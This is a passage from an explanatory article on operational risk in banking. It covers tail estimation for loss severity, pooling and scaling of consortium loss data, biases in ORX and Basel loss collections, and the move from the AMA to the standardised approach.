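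Some of the oddity comes from extending the curve too far. No bank can lose an infinite amount, but a fitted curve doesn't show where losses must stop. In the severity example of Lambrigger and colleagues, the industry data gives about a 1% chance that the tail index is below 1, which means an infinite average loss. They say a modeller can easily rule this out by restricting the index to values above 1. This makes the capital figure better behaved, but only by assumption, and it overrides the data if the losses are evidence of a heavier tail.

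Dutta and Perry took a different approach in a 2006 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, which Hadley and colleagues describe. They called a severity distribution "realistic" only if it led to capital of no more than 3% of the bank's assets, so a curve could fit the losses closely and still fail. They also used the more flexible g-and-h distribution, which has four parameters, while the generalised Pareto distribution has two besides its threshold. The g-and-h distribution can also have an infinite average, because its parameter h plays the same role as the tail shape. The disagreement is therefore more about how heavy the tails of operational losses are, and which curve to trust beyond the data, than about whether the tails are heavy.

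A fit can pass the 3% test and still imply an infinite average loss. A bank with €100 billion of assets would have a limit of €3 billion. In the earlier example, a tail shape of 1.25 gives a 1-in-1,000-year loss of about €1.9 billion, which passes even though the average is infinite. A shape of 1.6, at the top of the range for a single bank, gives €13 billion and fails. The test is a useful check on a fit to five losses. It is harder to defend when the fit uses hundreds, because the 3% is a judgement about what capital should be, and a modeller who applies it partly chooses the answer in advance. Hadley and colleagues also point out that the test doesn't show which of a bank's cells has the bad fit.

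A larger pool would not fully settle how large the rarest losses could be. In the example with a tail shape of 0.8, a lognormal curve, which always has a finite average, can match the median and 90% quantile of the generalised Pareto curve for the same excesses. Both curves put a typical large loss at about €1.9 million and the amount that one large loss in ten exceeds at about €7.6 million. At the 99% quantile, the generalised Pareto curve gives €50 million and the lognormal €34 million, but a pool of 400 large losses would have only about four beyond that point. For the 1-in-1,000-year loss, the generalised Pareto curve gives €180 million and the lognormal €78 million.

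A bank that picks the best-fitting curve each year may switch curves from one year to the next. Hadley and colleagues say that a cell's capital is then likely to change dramatically, even if the bank's losses have barely changed. Regulators later counted this instability against the models.

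## When is one bank's loss evidence about another bank?

The pool of 80 banks gave a useful estimate because the example assumed that they all shared one severity curve. The members of a real pool also need matching curves, at least after a simple adjustment, an assumption statisticians call homogeneity. Two banks can satisfy it even if one loses far more money than the other. If a large bank's losses are twice the size of a small bank's, halving them makes the two sets comparable. But multiplying every loss by the same number changes only the curve's scale, not the shape of its tail. If the large bank is also more prone to extreme losses relative to its ordinary ones, no multiplier can make its records fit the small bank.

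### Mixing a retail bank with an investment bank

Two invented banks each suffer one loss above €1 million every two years on average. The retail bank loses money mainly to card fraud and processing errors, and its tail shape is 0.4. The investment bank has traders and large corporate clients, and its tail shape is 0.9. Both have a scale of €1 million. The table shows the 1-in-1,000-year loss that either bank would estimate from pools with different members, using the peaks-over-threshold formula and assuming it fits the pooled losses perfectly.

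| Large losses in the pool | Estimated 1-in-1,000-year loss |
|---|---|
| All from retail banks | €29 million |
| Nine in ten from retail banks | €49 million |
| Half from each | €161 million |
| All from investment banks | €298 million |

With an even mix of losses from retail and investment banks, the retail bank's estimate is more than five times the right figure, and the investment bank's is little more than half of it. If nine in ten losses come from retail banks, the investment bank's estimate is about a sixth of the right figure. Recruiting more retail banks would make the pool's estimate more precise but, for the investment bank, less accurate.

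### Do banks share a severity curve?

Kiss and Homolya cite *Capital and Risk* (de Fontnouvelle, Dejesus-Rueff and colleagues, 2006) in support of pooling. They report that its tests did not reject the hypothesis that similar institutions have the same severity distribution. The same team had estimated a tail shape of about 0.65 in 2003, from two databases of publicly reported losses. The 2006 result is fairly weak evidence that the distributions are the same, though, because a test with only a few large losses from each bank may miss a real difference.

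Three members of the team, de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan, also studied banks' internal records in *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques* (2007). They chose six large international banks from the Basel Committee's 2002 collection because their records seemed relatively complete, and fitted curves separately to each bank's 2001 losses above €10,000. The table gives the lowest and highest tail shapes from fitting the generalised Pareto distribution to all the losses in a category.

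| Category | Banks | Lowest shape | Highest shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | 4 | 1.02 | 1.31 |
| External fraud | 6 | 0.63 | 1.17 |
| Employment practices | 4 | −0.15 | 0.50 |
| Clients, products and business practices | 3 | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| Execution, delivery and process management | 6 | 0.71 | 1.42 |
| Trading and sales | 4 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Retail banking | 6 | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Payment and settlement | 3 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
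| Asset management | 4 | 0.37 | 1.64 |

The researchers thought many of these values were implausibly high, and a single curve fitted to every loss describes the largest ones poorly. The differences between banks are still informative. Employment losses had the lightest tail of any event type at every bank measured, and losses involving clients and products had some of the heaviest. The business lines in the last four rows followed no consistent order, and asset management had nearly the lightest tail at one bank and the heaviest in the whole table at another. A bank looking for relevant outside losses may therefore do better matching on event type than on business line. Colombo and Quartu also worked by event type in *Scaling in op risk data*, which used ORX records to test how much banks differ.

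De Fontnouvelle and colleagues then estimated the tail from the largest losses alone, with a correction for small samples. The tail shape ranged from 0.50 to 0.86 across the six banks and was 0.68 for all six together, close to the 0.65 from public data. Even that range makes a large difference to capital. In a comment printed with their paper, the consultant Andrew Kuritzkes compared hypothetical banks that each had 20 losses above $1 million a year and differed only in tail shape. The bank with the lightest tail needed $208 million of capital, and the one with the heaviest needed $4.3 billion. With the combined shape, both would have held $935 million, which is more than four times what the first bank needed and less than a quarter of what the second needed.

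Kuritzkes asked whether the gaps between the banks came from real differences in risk or from measurement error. The answer depends on which standard error one uses. One bank had a shape of 0.82, estimated from 180 losses, and another had 0.55, from 200. By the formula in the previous section, that gap is about one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce. But the researchers started from the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the large losses relative to the threshold. If the tail follows an exact power law, its standard error is only ξ/√*n*, and the gap is nearly four standard errors. Their small-sample correction makes the estimates less precise, so the correct figure is probably between the two. With one year of data, they could not rule out a light tail at any of the six banks.

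Kiss and Homolya cite a 2009 study of American financial firms by Chernobai, Jorion and Yu, which found that operational loss events were strongly linked to characteristics of the firm and less to the state of the economy. This finding can be true alongside the one in *Capital and Risk*, although Kiss and Homolya contrast the two. A badly run bank may have more frauds than a well-run one, while the frauds at each follow a similar spread of sizes. This would justify the common practice of estimating frequency from a bank's own losses and severity from a mixture of its own and other banks' losses.

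### Converting a loss to a bank of another size

Three things drive the size of a loss, according to Cope and Wills, in *Not all are created equal*: where a bank operates, what business it is in and how big it is. The insurers' pool ORIC also found that its losses needed scaling, as Selvaggi reports in *It's all relative*. The usual way to adjust for size is to assume that losses grow as a power of it:

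converted loss = original loss × (size of the bank using the record / size of the bank that had the loss)^*α*

The exponent *α* measures how strongly a bank's size affects its losses. If *α* is 0, size has no effect, and if it is 1, a bank twice as large has losses twice as large. Suppose a bank with a gross income of €16 billion loses €80 million to a fraud, and a bank with a gross income of €1 billion wants to know what a similar fraud would cost it.

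| Exponent | Multiplier | Converted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | €80 million |
| 0.25 | 1/2 | €40 million |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | €20 million |
| 1 | 1/16 | €5 million |

An exponent of 1, which makes each loss grow in proportion to bank size, is probably too high because large banks also have more losses. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues estimated about 8.2 losses a year for every billion dollars of assets, assuming that the number grows in proportion to size. On that assumption, a bank 16 times as large would lose 256 times as much in total with an exponent of 1, and 32 times as much with an exponent of 0.25.

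To estimate the exponent, an analyst can plot the logarithm of each loss against the logarithm of the bank's size and take the slope of the line through the points. Reporting thresholds can badly distort this estimate. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues point out that a power law looks the same at every scale, so if half of the losses above $1 are below $10, half of those above $1 million are below $10 million. Suppose that a large bank's losses are exactly twice the size of a small bank's, and both follow a power law with a shape of 0.8. Above a €20,000 threshold, the two banks' loss amounts have the same distribution. If the banks have the same number of losses in all, the large bank has about 2.4 times as many above the threshold. An analyst who compared only the amounts would conclude that bank size doesn't affect loss amounts. Real losses don't follow an exact power law all the way down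 to €20,000, so the distortion is usually smaller, but it still pulls the exponent towards zero.

Cope and Labbi, in *Operational loss scaling by exposure indicators*, developed a "quantile matching" method to deal with this threshold problem when they studied how ORX members' losses varied with region and firm size. They also used quantile regression, which measures the effect of size separately at different points of the distribution, such as the median loss and the loss that only one in 100 exceeds. They then tested whether size only shifts the distribution of losses on a logarithmic scale or also stretches it. If size only shifts the distribution, the same multiplier converts every loss at one bank to the scale of a bank of a different size. If size also stretches it, a €500 million fraud needs a different multiplier from a €50,000 error, and the two banks have different tail shapes.

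A conversion also moves the threshold. With a multiplier of 2, a small bank's losses of €20,000 and above become losses of €40,000 and above at the large bank. If the large bank adds them to its own records, it has only its own losses between €20,000 and €40,000, so it has to discard that range or correct for the gap.

The effect of a firm's country on its losses can be confused with the effect of its size. In *Operational Risk, the Legal System and Governance Indicators*, Moosa, Li and Naughton (2013) analysed 4,388 losses in 57 countries and found that the average loss was larger in countries with larger economies and higher incomes. Larger economies tend to have larger firms, so firm size may explain part of this pattern.

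### Biases in the records

Even if two banks really do share a curve, the records that reach the analyst may not represent it.

Merging loss data from sources with different reporting thresholds makes large losses look too common unless the analyst corrects for the difference. The commercial database Algo OpData only includes losses of at least $1 million, according to Shevchenko and Peters, far above the usual thresholds of banks and pools. Suppose a bank has 100 losses of its own, one of them above $1 million, and adds 20 from the commercial database. Then 21 of the 120 losses, or 17.5%, are above $1 million, compared with 1% of the bank's own losses. The bank can avoid this distortion by using the commercial records only to fit the part of its loss distribution above $1 million.

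Loss databases omit the losses that made banks fail, which makes the tail of the loss distribution look too light. In the discussion of de Fontnouvelle and colleagues' paper, the economist Darrell Duffie pointed out that a firm's capital limits the size of the losses it can contribute to a database. A €1 billion fraud would destroy a bank with €600 million of capital, but a bank with €50 billion would survive and report it, so the pool would contain such losses only from large banks. An estimate of the scaling exponent from that pool would overstate the effect of bank size, and a small bank would wrongly conclude that frauds of that size happen only to larger banks.

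Databases built from news reports over-represent large losses, which makes the tail look too heavy. If a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to be reported, a true tail shape of 0.65 would look like 0.81. For a bank with one loss above €1 million every two years and a scale parameter of €1 million, this would raise the estimated 1-in-1,000-year loss from €87 million to about €190 million. The bias disappears above the size at which every loss is reported. Public records and the six banks' internal records gave similar tail shapes, which is somewhat reassuring, although the researchers used quite different methods on the two sets.

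Late discovery makes recent years look safer than they were. In the ORX records that Aldasoro and colleagues studied, banks took an average of 435 days to find and book a loss. If the delays were exponentially distributed with that average, the pool would hold only about 32% of a year's losses when the year ended, 71% of the losses from the year before, and 87% of those from the year before that. An analyst who dated losses by when they occurred would see them falling steeply in recent years even if the risk had not changed. Dividing each year's count by the expected share corrects the frequency, but the severity estimate may still be too low, because big lawsuits are among the slowest losses to reach their full amount.

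### Choosing relevant peers

Banks can also try to avoid the homogeneity problem by using only records from similar banks. Hadley and colleagues advise filtering external data to suit the bank's size and scope, and ORX's regional exchanges are one way to narrow the group. Filtering makes the remaining records more relevant but leaves fewer of them. If a bank keeps only 100 of a pool's 400 large losses, the standard error of the tail shape doubles from 0.09 to 0.18. The narrower group would have to be considerably more like the bank than the full pool is to make up for the lost precision.

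Cope's *Modeling Operational Loss Severity Distributions from Consortium Data* clusters types of loss that have similar distributions and pools the losses in each cluster, so that as few curves as possible describe the whole database. The method, which Cope applied to ORX's global database, can first rescale the losses to make their distributions more alike. But when a category has few large losses, it is easy to mistake two different tails for similar ones, and those are the categories for which a bank most needs outside data.

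Filtering by hand also lets a bank leave out losses it would rather ignore. After a rogue trading case elsewhere, a bank might argue that its own traders can't settle their trades and remove the loss from its model. That could be a good reason, but removing the loss also lowers the bank's capital requirement, so few banks would look for reasons to keep it. Choosing the filter before looking at the amounts would reduce this bias. A bank's small losses may also help it judge whether a large loss elsewhere is relevant. Ken Abbott, another participant in the discussion of the six-bank paper, said that in his experience small losses could point to weaknesses in a process that might cause very large losses in other circumstances. A bank that regularly finds minor unauthorised trades has less reason to dismiss a rogue trading loss at another bank.

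### Models, or only scenarios and benchmarks?

Nobody can check homogeneity well in the part of the curve that matters most, so a bank could keep pooled losses out of its model and use them only to compare itself with its peers and to prompt its experts. Horbenko and colleagues note that it is far from clear in advance whether one bank's loss could happen at another, or on what scale. Adding the loss to a model means assuming that it could. In a scenario exercise, the bank's managers would read about the loss, ask which of their own controls would have stopped it, and estimate what it would cost them. They can also consider a particular process, such as approving loans against stored grain, while external data is sorted only into Basel's broad categories, according to Shevchenko and Peters.

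A mistake in a capital model can also do more damage than a misleading benchmark, which mostly sends managers to look at the wrong department. Torresetti and Nordio warn in *Scaling operational loss data and its systemic risk implications* that using external losses without scaling them could distort capital charges, and could even create systemic risk if a whole banking system relies on one consortium's data. If the pooled figure for some risk is too low, all the banks that use it will be short of capital for that risk at the same time.

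But banks that use scenarios still have to estimate a tail. Shevchenko and Peters report that experts find it easiest to say how often a loss above a given amount should occur. If an expert expects a loss above €10 million every 10 years and one above €100 million every 100 years, this implies a tail shape of 1. If the second answer is 200 years, the shape is about 0.77. Few people can tell a 100-year event from a 200-year event by intuition. Shevchenko and Peters call scenario analysis very subjective and say that banks should combine it with actual losses.

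Banks that use pooled losses in models can also argue that relying only on their own losses would be worse. In the previous section, the bank with only five large losses had a standard error of 0.8 from its own data, against 0.09 for the pool. The pool's estimate also has a second error, the difference between the bank's true shape and the average. If the two kinds of error are combined by adding their squares, the pool is the better guide unless that difference exceeds about 0.79. Among the six banks, the largest difference from the combined figure was 0.18, and some of that was probably noise.

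The argument for pooling is much weaker for a bank with many losses. With 200 large losses, a bank's standard error is about 0.12, and its own records are the better guide if it differs from the pool's average by 0.08 or more. So a large bank may have little use for pooled data on common losses such as card fraud, but still need it for rare ones such as rogue trading.

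## What have the pools shown?

In 2025, the 79 banks in ORX's 2026 summary had their lowest total gross loss in five years, although the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled. Losses were already low in 2024, when ORX's banks lost €13.8 billion, compared with an average of €23.8 billion over the previous five years. ORX's insurers lost €473 million that year, against an average of €761 million.

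External fraud followed a different pattern. Banks reported 34,445 cases in 2024, down from a peak of 39,651 in 2022 but still high. The frauds usually cost about €2.9 billion a year, or roughly €85,000 each, but cost €6.8 billion in 2020.

A single loss can change the average severity of an event type. Suppose banks have 1,000 technology failures a year, costing €200,000 each on average. One extra outage costing €400 million would triple the average, even if the other 1,000 failures were no worse than before.

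### The average loss is not a typical loss

ORX's database contains 1,292,110 loss events totalling €674 billion, an average of about €520,000 per event, or 26 times the €20,000 reporting threshold. If every loss followed a single power law starting at the threshold, the average would be €20,000 / (1 − ξ), where a higher ξ means a heavier tail. Matching the observed average would require ξ to be about 0.96, just below 1, where the average becomes infinite. Half of all losses would then be below €39,000, and only about 3% would be above the average.

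A single curve describes the largest losses poorly, so 0.96 is not a good figure for a capital model. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues estimated 0.68 from the largest losses at six banks. But any curve that starts at €20,000 and has a mean of €520,000 must include a few very large losses.

The average has also grown. ORX's first report, covering its first five years, counted 63,554 events worth €21.8 billion, according to *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*. That is about €343,000 per event. Inflation and the large settlements that followed the 2008 financial crisis explain part of the increase. With a tail this heavy, the average also tends to rise as a database grows.

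### The Basel Committee's 2008 collection

The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) describes supervisors' own collection, in which 121 banks from 17 countries voluntarily took part and 119 sent loss data. The Committee asked for at least three years of records, which most banks provided. National supervisors replaced each bank's name with a code and deleted comments that might identify it before passing the losses on. They withheld the banks' income and capital figures and instead sent ratios calculated from them, shuffled among the banks in their country. The Committee mostly published medians, and gave no percentiles for groups of fewer than four banks.

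The banks submitted 10.6 million losses worth €59.6 billion. Losses of €20,000 or more were 1.6% of the events but 90% of the total value. A pool with ORX's €20,000 threshold therefore misses nearly all the events but only about a tenth of the cost. The table shows these larger losses by region, with averages calculated from the Committee's totals.

| Region | Banks | Losses of €20,000 or more, per bank | Average size |
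|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 11 | 304 | €300,000 |
| Europe, including South Africa | 60 | 1,268 | €260,000 |
| Japan | 18 | 139 | €321,000 |
| North America | 21 | 3,078 | €467,000 |
| Brazil and India | 9 | 2,813 | €76,000 |

The counts per bank are not adjusted for a bank's size or for the number of years its data covered. After adjusting for assets, income and capital, the Committee still found far fewer losses at the typical Japanese bank and more at the typical bank in North America, Brazil and India. Brazilian banks had many losses from labour lawsuits. Across all regions, the typical bank each year had 0.82 losses of €20,000 or more per billion euros of assets, and the middle half of banks had between 0.36 and 1.66.

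The Basel Committee concluded that the severity of losses was broadly similar across regions. It compared the 95th percentile of each bank's losses, the amount that one loss in 20 exceeds, which was €418,400 at the median bank. Capital depends on losses hundreds of times larger, so the comparison is weak evidence that the largest losses are also similar across regions. The 95th percentile also varied by business line, and was about €4.7 million in corporate finance.

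The 20 largest losses in the collection came to €17.6 billion, or 29.5% of the total amount lost. Without them, the average among losses of €20,000 or more would fall from €312,000 to €210,000. The North American average is high partly because of a few losses in 2002 from accounting frauds at banks' corporate clients.

Execution errors made up 31% of losses of €20,000 or more by number, external fraud 26%, and clients, products and business practices 18%. The last category accounted for 52% of the amount lost because a few banks had very large losses, but execution errors cost more at the median bank. The shares had changed a great deal since the Committee's 2002 collection.

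| Share of losses | 2002 collection | 2008 collection |
|---|---|---|
| External fraud, by number | 44% | 26% |
| Execution errors, by number | 35% | 31% |
| Damage to physical assets, by amount | 29% | 1% |
| Commercial banking, by amount | 35% | 8% |
| Corporate finance, by amount | 2% | 28% |

The 2002 collection covered only 2001, the year of the September 11 attacks, which explains the share for physical damage. The fall in external fraud may have more to do with recording than with crime. Many banks tracked fraud before they began tracking other operational losses, so their early data overrepresented fraud. The two collections also used different loss thresholds, €10,000 and €20,000.

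### How long losses take to surface

The ORX records that Aldasoro and colleagues studied ran to early 2019, but they dropped everything after 2017 because many recent losses had not yet reached the pool. The lag between an event and its appearance in the accounts averages 435 days, but the averages for different event types vary widely. The last column of the table is a rough calculation that assumes the delays are exponentially distributed with these averages.

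| Event type | Days to discover | Further days to book | Share of a year's events booked by the end of the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and infrastructure | 77 | 63 | 97% |
| Disasters | 60 | 132 | 93% |
| External fraud | 117 | 81 | 93% |
| Transactions and process management | 254 | 143 | 74% |
| Internal fraud | 299 | 149 | 70% |
| Employee-related | 165 | 448 | 58% |
| Business practices | 566 | 261 | 48% |

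Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that internal fraud takes a long time to find because the culprits hide it, and that legal proceedings cause the delay for losses from business practices. Banks in Western Europe took 403 days on average to discover a loss and 110 to book it, while banks in North America took 146 and 150. The true averages are probably longer, since the data don't include undiscovered fraud.

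### Losses and the economic cycle

Losses rose sharply after the 2008 crisis, peaking in 2009 by date of discovery and in 2011 by date of recognition. Most of the rise came from improper business practices at large banks, which became more costly but not more frequent. For example, banks paid heavy fines years after selling unsuitable mortgage-backed securities in 2005 and 2006.

Aldasoro and colleagues then tested whether losses in six regions were associated with earlier economic conditions. They measured credit booms by how far lending, as a share of GDP, had risen above its long-run trend. When this gap was one standard deviation larger, losses relative to income were 8% higher after one year and 9% after two. Loose monetary policy was more strongly associated with later losses. When interest rates were one standard deviation lower relative to the Taylor rule, a formula for setting rates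 based on inflation and economic output, losses were 16% higher after one year and 21% after two.

In these tests the number of losses rose but their size did not, which seems to contradict the account of the crisis. The results probably differ because the tests remove any change that affected every region in the same quarter, and so remove much of the global crisis. They measure only differences between regions, and a small region counts as much as North America. The credit result is also the weaker of the two statistically. The abstract of the 2023 journal version by Aldasoro and colleagues mentions monetary policy but no longer mentions credit booms.

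They also found lower losses in regions with better supervision, which they scored on an index that ranged from 0.56 to 1 in their data. They say a rise of 0.1 in the index went with a 67% fall in losses relative to income a year later, and a fall of more than 200% over two years. The second figure can't be right, because losses can't fall by more than 100%. Their regression coefficients imply falls of about 41% and 51%. Because the standard error is large, the one-year fall could be anywhere from 3% to 64%. The index changes slowly, which makes it hard to separate the effect of supervision from other lasting changes in a region.

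### How much of this is cyber risk?

ORX's event types did not identify cyberattacks, so Aldasoro and colleagues made a low and a high estimate. The low one counts technology failures and damage to computer systems, including ordinary power cuts. These make up almost 14,000 events, or about 2% of the total. The high one adds rogue trading, theft by employees, and all theft and fraud by outsiders, so it would count both the Barings loss and a forged cheque. The actual amount probably lies between the two, but the range is too wide to be much use.

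On either estimate, cyber losses were a small part of the total, although they jumped in 2016, mainly at small and medium-sized banks. Losses in a very bad year could be larger. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated the level that a year's cyber losses would exceed only once in 1,000 years. Their estimate was 0.25% to 0.65% of the banks' income using a simple formula, and up to 4.2% using a method that gives more weight to extreme losses.

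The estimate for operational losses overall also depended on the method. Two methods gave 5.7% and 11.8% of income from the same records of more than 700,000 pooled losses. A later version of the study, in Leach's (2021) thesis *Cyber risk, operational risk and digital currency*, widens the range to between 2% and 12%. Leach did the empirical work for both versions.

### Are losses really falling?

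ORX attributes the fall in 2024 mainly to fewer problems with business practices and transactions. Losses of these types are among the slowest to appear in banks' accounts, while external fraud, which banks usually book within a year, stayed high. Delays in booking losses would therefore produce the same pattern.

How much this matters depends on how ORX assigns losses to years. If it uses the event date, the 2024 total is still incomplete. If it uses the recognition date, no event is missing, but the total comes largely from mistakes made in 2022 or earlier, and it can still grow as banks revise the amounts.

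ORX reports that banks had 19% fewer loss events in 2024 than in 2019, and says the nature of the events and the reporting requirements may explain part of the drop. Its research director, Steve Bishop, also suggests that banks have become more aware of operational risk, manage it better and use more digital processes. Inflation pushes small losses above a fixed reporting threshold, so if ORX has not changed its threshold, the number of comparable events has fallen by more than 19%.

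The amounts are harder to interpret. A single legal settlement of €5 billion would have raised the 2024 total to €18.8 billion and closed half the gap with the five-year average. The decline from the post-crisis peak is well supported, because Aldasoro and colleagues still found it after leaving out the most recent records. It is too early to be as confident about 2024 and 2025. Comparing today's 2024 total with the revised figure in three or four years would be a better test.

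### What banks fear and what they record

Operational risk managers rank information security and cyber risk highest in ORX's Top Risk Review, a survey of their concerns. Bishop says the loss data supports this ranking, citing the high number of external frauds. That evidence is thin because fraud cases in 2024 were 13% below their 2022 peak and their cost was roughly stable. The category also includes scams in which criminals persuade customers to send them money without breaking into any bank's systems.

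Incident reports to supervisors show a similar pattern. In June 2026, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities (ESAs, 2026) published their first annual report on the major technology incidents that firms must report under DORA. Firms reported an average of 282 a month in 2025, according to nocash.ro's *ESAs publish first Report on major ICT incidents under DORA* (2026), a trade news article. Only 10% concerned cybersecurity, and most came from system failures and external events. But these figures don't measure the cost of incidents, and a manager who worries about cyberattacks may be thinking of one catastrophic attack that has not happened yet.

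The 2008 collection allows a more direct comparison, because 65 banks also submitted 9,687 of their own scenarios. At many banks, scenarios above €10 million outnumbered recorded losses of that size by about 20 to one. A scenario might describe something that happens once a century, so this ratio doesn't mean that the banks expected 20 times as many losses. At the median bank, the scenarios implied that such losses would occur about 2.4 times as often as the bank's records implied.

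For losses above €1 million, scenarios and loss records agreed more closely at banks using the AMA. Their scenarios implied about 640 such losses a year per trillion euros of income, while their records showed about 816. At other banks, the scenarios implied 993 and the records showed 288. Those banks' scenarios may have been too pessimistic, or their records may have been missing losses. The Committee thought that the AMA banks had better systems for both scenarios and loss records.

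Banks may also have underestimated the tail. The typical bank expected a loss above €88 million once in 100 years and one above €194 million, only 2.2 times as large, once in 1,000 years. This implies a tail shape of about 0.34. With a shape of 0.68, the 1-in-1,000-year loss would be 4.8 times the 1-in-100-year loss, or about €420 million. The comparison is approximate because the two amounts are medians across banks. Some banks instead assumed extremely large losses, and the largest single scenario was €101.2 billion, more than all the recorded losses combined.

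### Did pooling reduce losses?

None of these collections can show whether pooling prevented any losses. ORX's members lost more relative to their income in the years after the crisis than in the pool's early years, and less after that. But new rules, heavy fines and the move to digital banking affected banks inside and outside the pool, and the data contains no comparable group of non-members.

Simple comparisons between banks can mislead. In the 2008 collection, banks using the AMA had to take outside loss data into account. Relative to their size, they had two to three times as many losses of €1 million or more as other banks. But AMA banks were also larger and more complex, and they had more experience of recording losses, so the difference is not evidence that using other banks' data causes losses.

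ORX could run a better test by comparing banks that joined early with similar banks that joined later, since new members submit their past losses. But banks usually find more losses as their recording improves, so joining might appear to increase losses. Counting only losses above €1 million would reduce this problem, because banks are less likely to miss large losses, but there would be few to count.

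Suppose 40 members and 40 similar non-members would each have one large loss every two years, but membership prevents a tenth of the members' losses. Over ten years, the non-members would expect 200 large losses and the members 180. The standard error of the difference is also about 20, so a real effect of this size could easily go undetected. Yet if the prevented losses averaged €5 million, the members would save about €100 million and pay roughly £21 million in membership and joining fees at 2026 prices.

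## How have regulators used loss data, and why did they drop the models built on it?

Regulators wanted loss data mainly to decide how much capital a bank should hold against losses, rather than to prevent them. Basel II gave banks three ways to calculate this amount. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016) describe the two simple formulas in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach for operational risk?* Under the basic formula, a bank held 15% of its average gross income over the past three years, ignoring any year in which that income was negative. Under the business-line formula, it multiplied the income of each of eight business lines by a fixed percentage between 12% and 18%. The third option, the advanced measurement approach (AMA), let a bank use its own model. According to the Basel Committee (2009), 42 of the 121 banks in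 the 2008 collection used the AMA, 51 used the business-line formula and 20 used the basic one.

### What the AMA required

A bank using the AMA had to hold enough capital to cover a year's operational losses in all but one year in 1,000. It could leave out the losses it expected in an ordinary year only if it showed its supervisor that it already covered them in another way, such as through provisions.

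The model had to use the bank's own losses, other banks' losses, scenarios and control factors. Control factors are measures of how well the bank is run, such as how often its systems go down or how many of its checks fail when tested. If a bank's payment system started failing more often, the bank could raise its estimate of future losses before the failures had caused any losses to record.

The AMA gave banks a reason to join pools because it required them to use other banks' losses as an input, and a model could lower their capital charge. A bank with a gross income of €10 billion would have held €1.5 billion in capital under the basic formula. A model that cut this by 25%, which Risk.net had reported was possible, would have lowered the requirement by €375 million.

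### How differently banks used the same inputs

Basel II did not tell banks how to combine the four inputs. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) shows that their methods varied widely. It covers 42 banks that were approved to use the AMA or were serious candidates: 20 in Europe and South Africa, 10 in North America, seven in Japan and five in Australia. They received the survey questionnaire in May 2008, a few months before the worst of the financial crisis.

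| Choice | What the Committee found |
|---|---|
| Smallest loss to record | Some banks set a high threshold to keep out trivial events, and others a low one to learn more |
| Lawsuits | Banks differed widely on when a legal loss entered the model |
| Recoveries | Some banks modelled losses before recoveries, and others after them |
| Number of cells | The choice could owe as much to the modeller's preferences as to the bank's risks |
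| Links between cells | A wide range of methods |
| Severity curve | A very wide range, although most banks modelled severity separately from frequency |
| Weight of the four inputs | A particularly broad range, which made banks hard to compare |

Each of these choices could change the capital figure considerably. In the earlier example, two curves fitted the same ordinary losses, but one gave a 1-in-1,000-year loss of €78 million and the other €180 million. The assumed links between cells matter about as much. Suppose two banks each have ten cells identical to the one that gave €180 million. One bank adds the ten figures together and holds €1.8 billion. The other persuades its supervisor that the cells are independent and holds about €1.14 billion, although its losses are the same.

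Banks had the same freedom with pooled data. One bank could mix other banks' losses with its own to fit its severity curve, so a rogue trading case elsewhere would raise its capital directly. Another could show the case to its experts when they wrote scenarios, and then give the scenarios little weight. The survey found that most banks used scenarios in some form but treated them very differently in their models, and that many still left control factors out of the calculation. Banks could therefore meet the same four requirements without using the information in comparable ways.

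In 2009 the Committee still hoped that banks' practices would converge. It had given banks flexibility because the field was young, and it asked them to narrow their differences on thresholds, legal losses and the number of cells.

### Why the Basel Committee withdrew the models

In December 2017 the Committee replaced the AMA and the simple formulas with one formula. The new rules took effect in the Basel framework in January 2023, although each country has to put them into its own law.

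Regulators dropped the models partly because banks' capital figures were hard to compare. Peters and colleagues, who wanted to keep the models, acknowledge that the variety of methods used under the AMA caused this problem. A supervisor who saw that one bank held twice as much capital as another couldn't tell whether it was riskier or had chosen a different curve. Banks also had an incentive to choose methods that gave low figures, because capital is expensive.

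The estimates were also unstable. A bank had so few large losses of its own that one more, or a switch to a better-fitting curve, could sharply change its capital requirement. Pooled data helped only if the other banks were similar. American regulators have since given a similar reason for abandoning models. Their latest proposal aims to avoid the "uncertainty and volatility" they associate with model-based methods, according to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026).

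The financial crisis exposed a problem with the timing of loss data. Peters and colleagues write that banks settled most of the lawsuits from 2007 and 2008 only in 2012 or 2013. Banks usually set money aside just a few weeks before settling. A bank that had mis-sold mortgage securities in 2006 might therefore know by 2010 that a huge loss was coming while its loss data showed little more than lawyers' fees. Its model would give too low a capital figure in the years when the bank most needed the capital. The figure would jump after the settlement, perhaps when the bank had already closed the business responsible. It could also fall abruptly, because a bank that set aside $1 billion and then won in court would have to delete the loss from its data.

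The two simple formulas had failed as well as the models. In 2014 the Committee observed that capital under these formulas had stayed level or fallen while operational losses grew in number and size. The formulas depended on gross income, which tends to fall when a bank is in trouble. Replacing the AMA with either of them would have made capital easier to compare but no better matched to the risk.

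### The standardised approach

The replacement, called the standardised approach, starts from the size of the bank's business and adjusts for its past losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision measures size with the business indicator, which combines interest, leases and dividends, fees and other services, and results from trading and other financial positions, averaged over three years. A trading loss of €500 million counts as much as a trading profit of €500 million, so a bad year in trading doesn't reduce the capital requirement.

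The bank calculates its business indicator component (BIC) by taking 12% of the first €1 billion of its business indicator, 15% of the amount between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. A bank with a business indicator of about €6.9 billion has a BIC of €1 billion.

Its loss component (LC) is 15 times its average yearly operational losses over the past ten years. The losses are net of recoveries, and events below €20,000 don't count, though national supervisors can raise this threshold to €100,000. The internal loss multiplier compares the two components:

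multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. The capital requirement is the BIC times the multiplier. If the two components are equal, the multiplier is 1.

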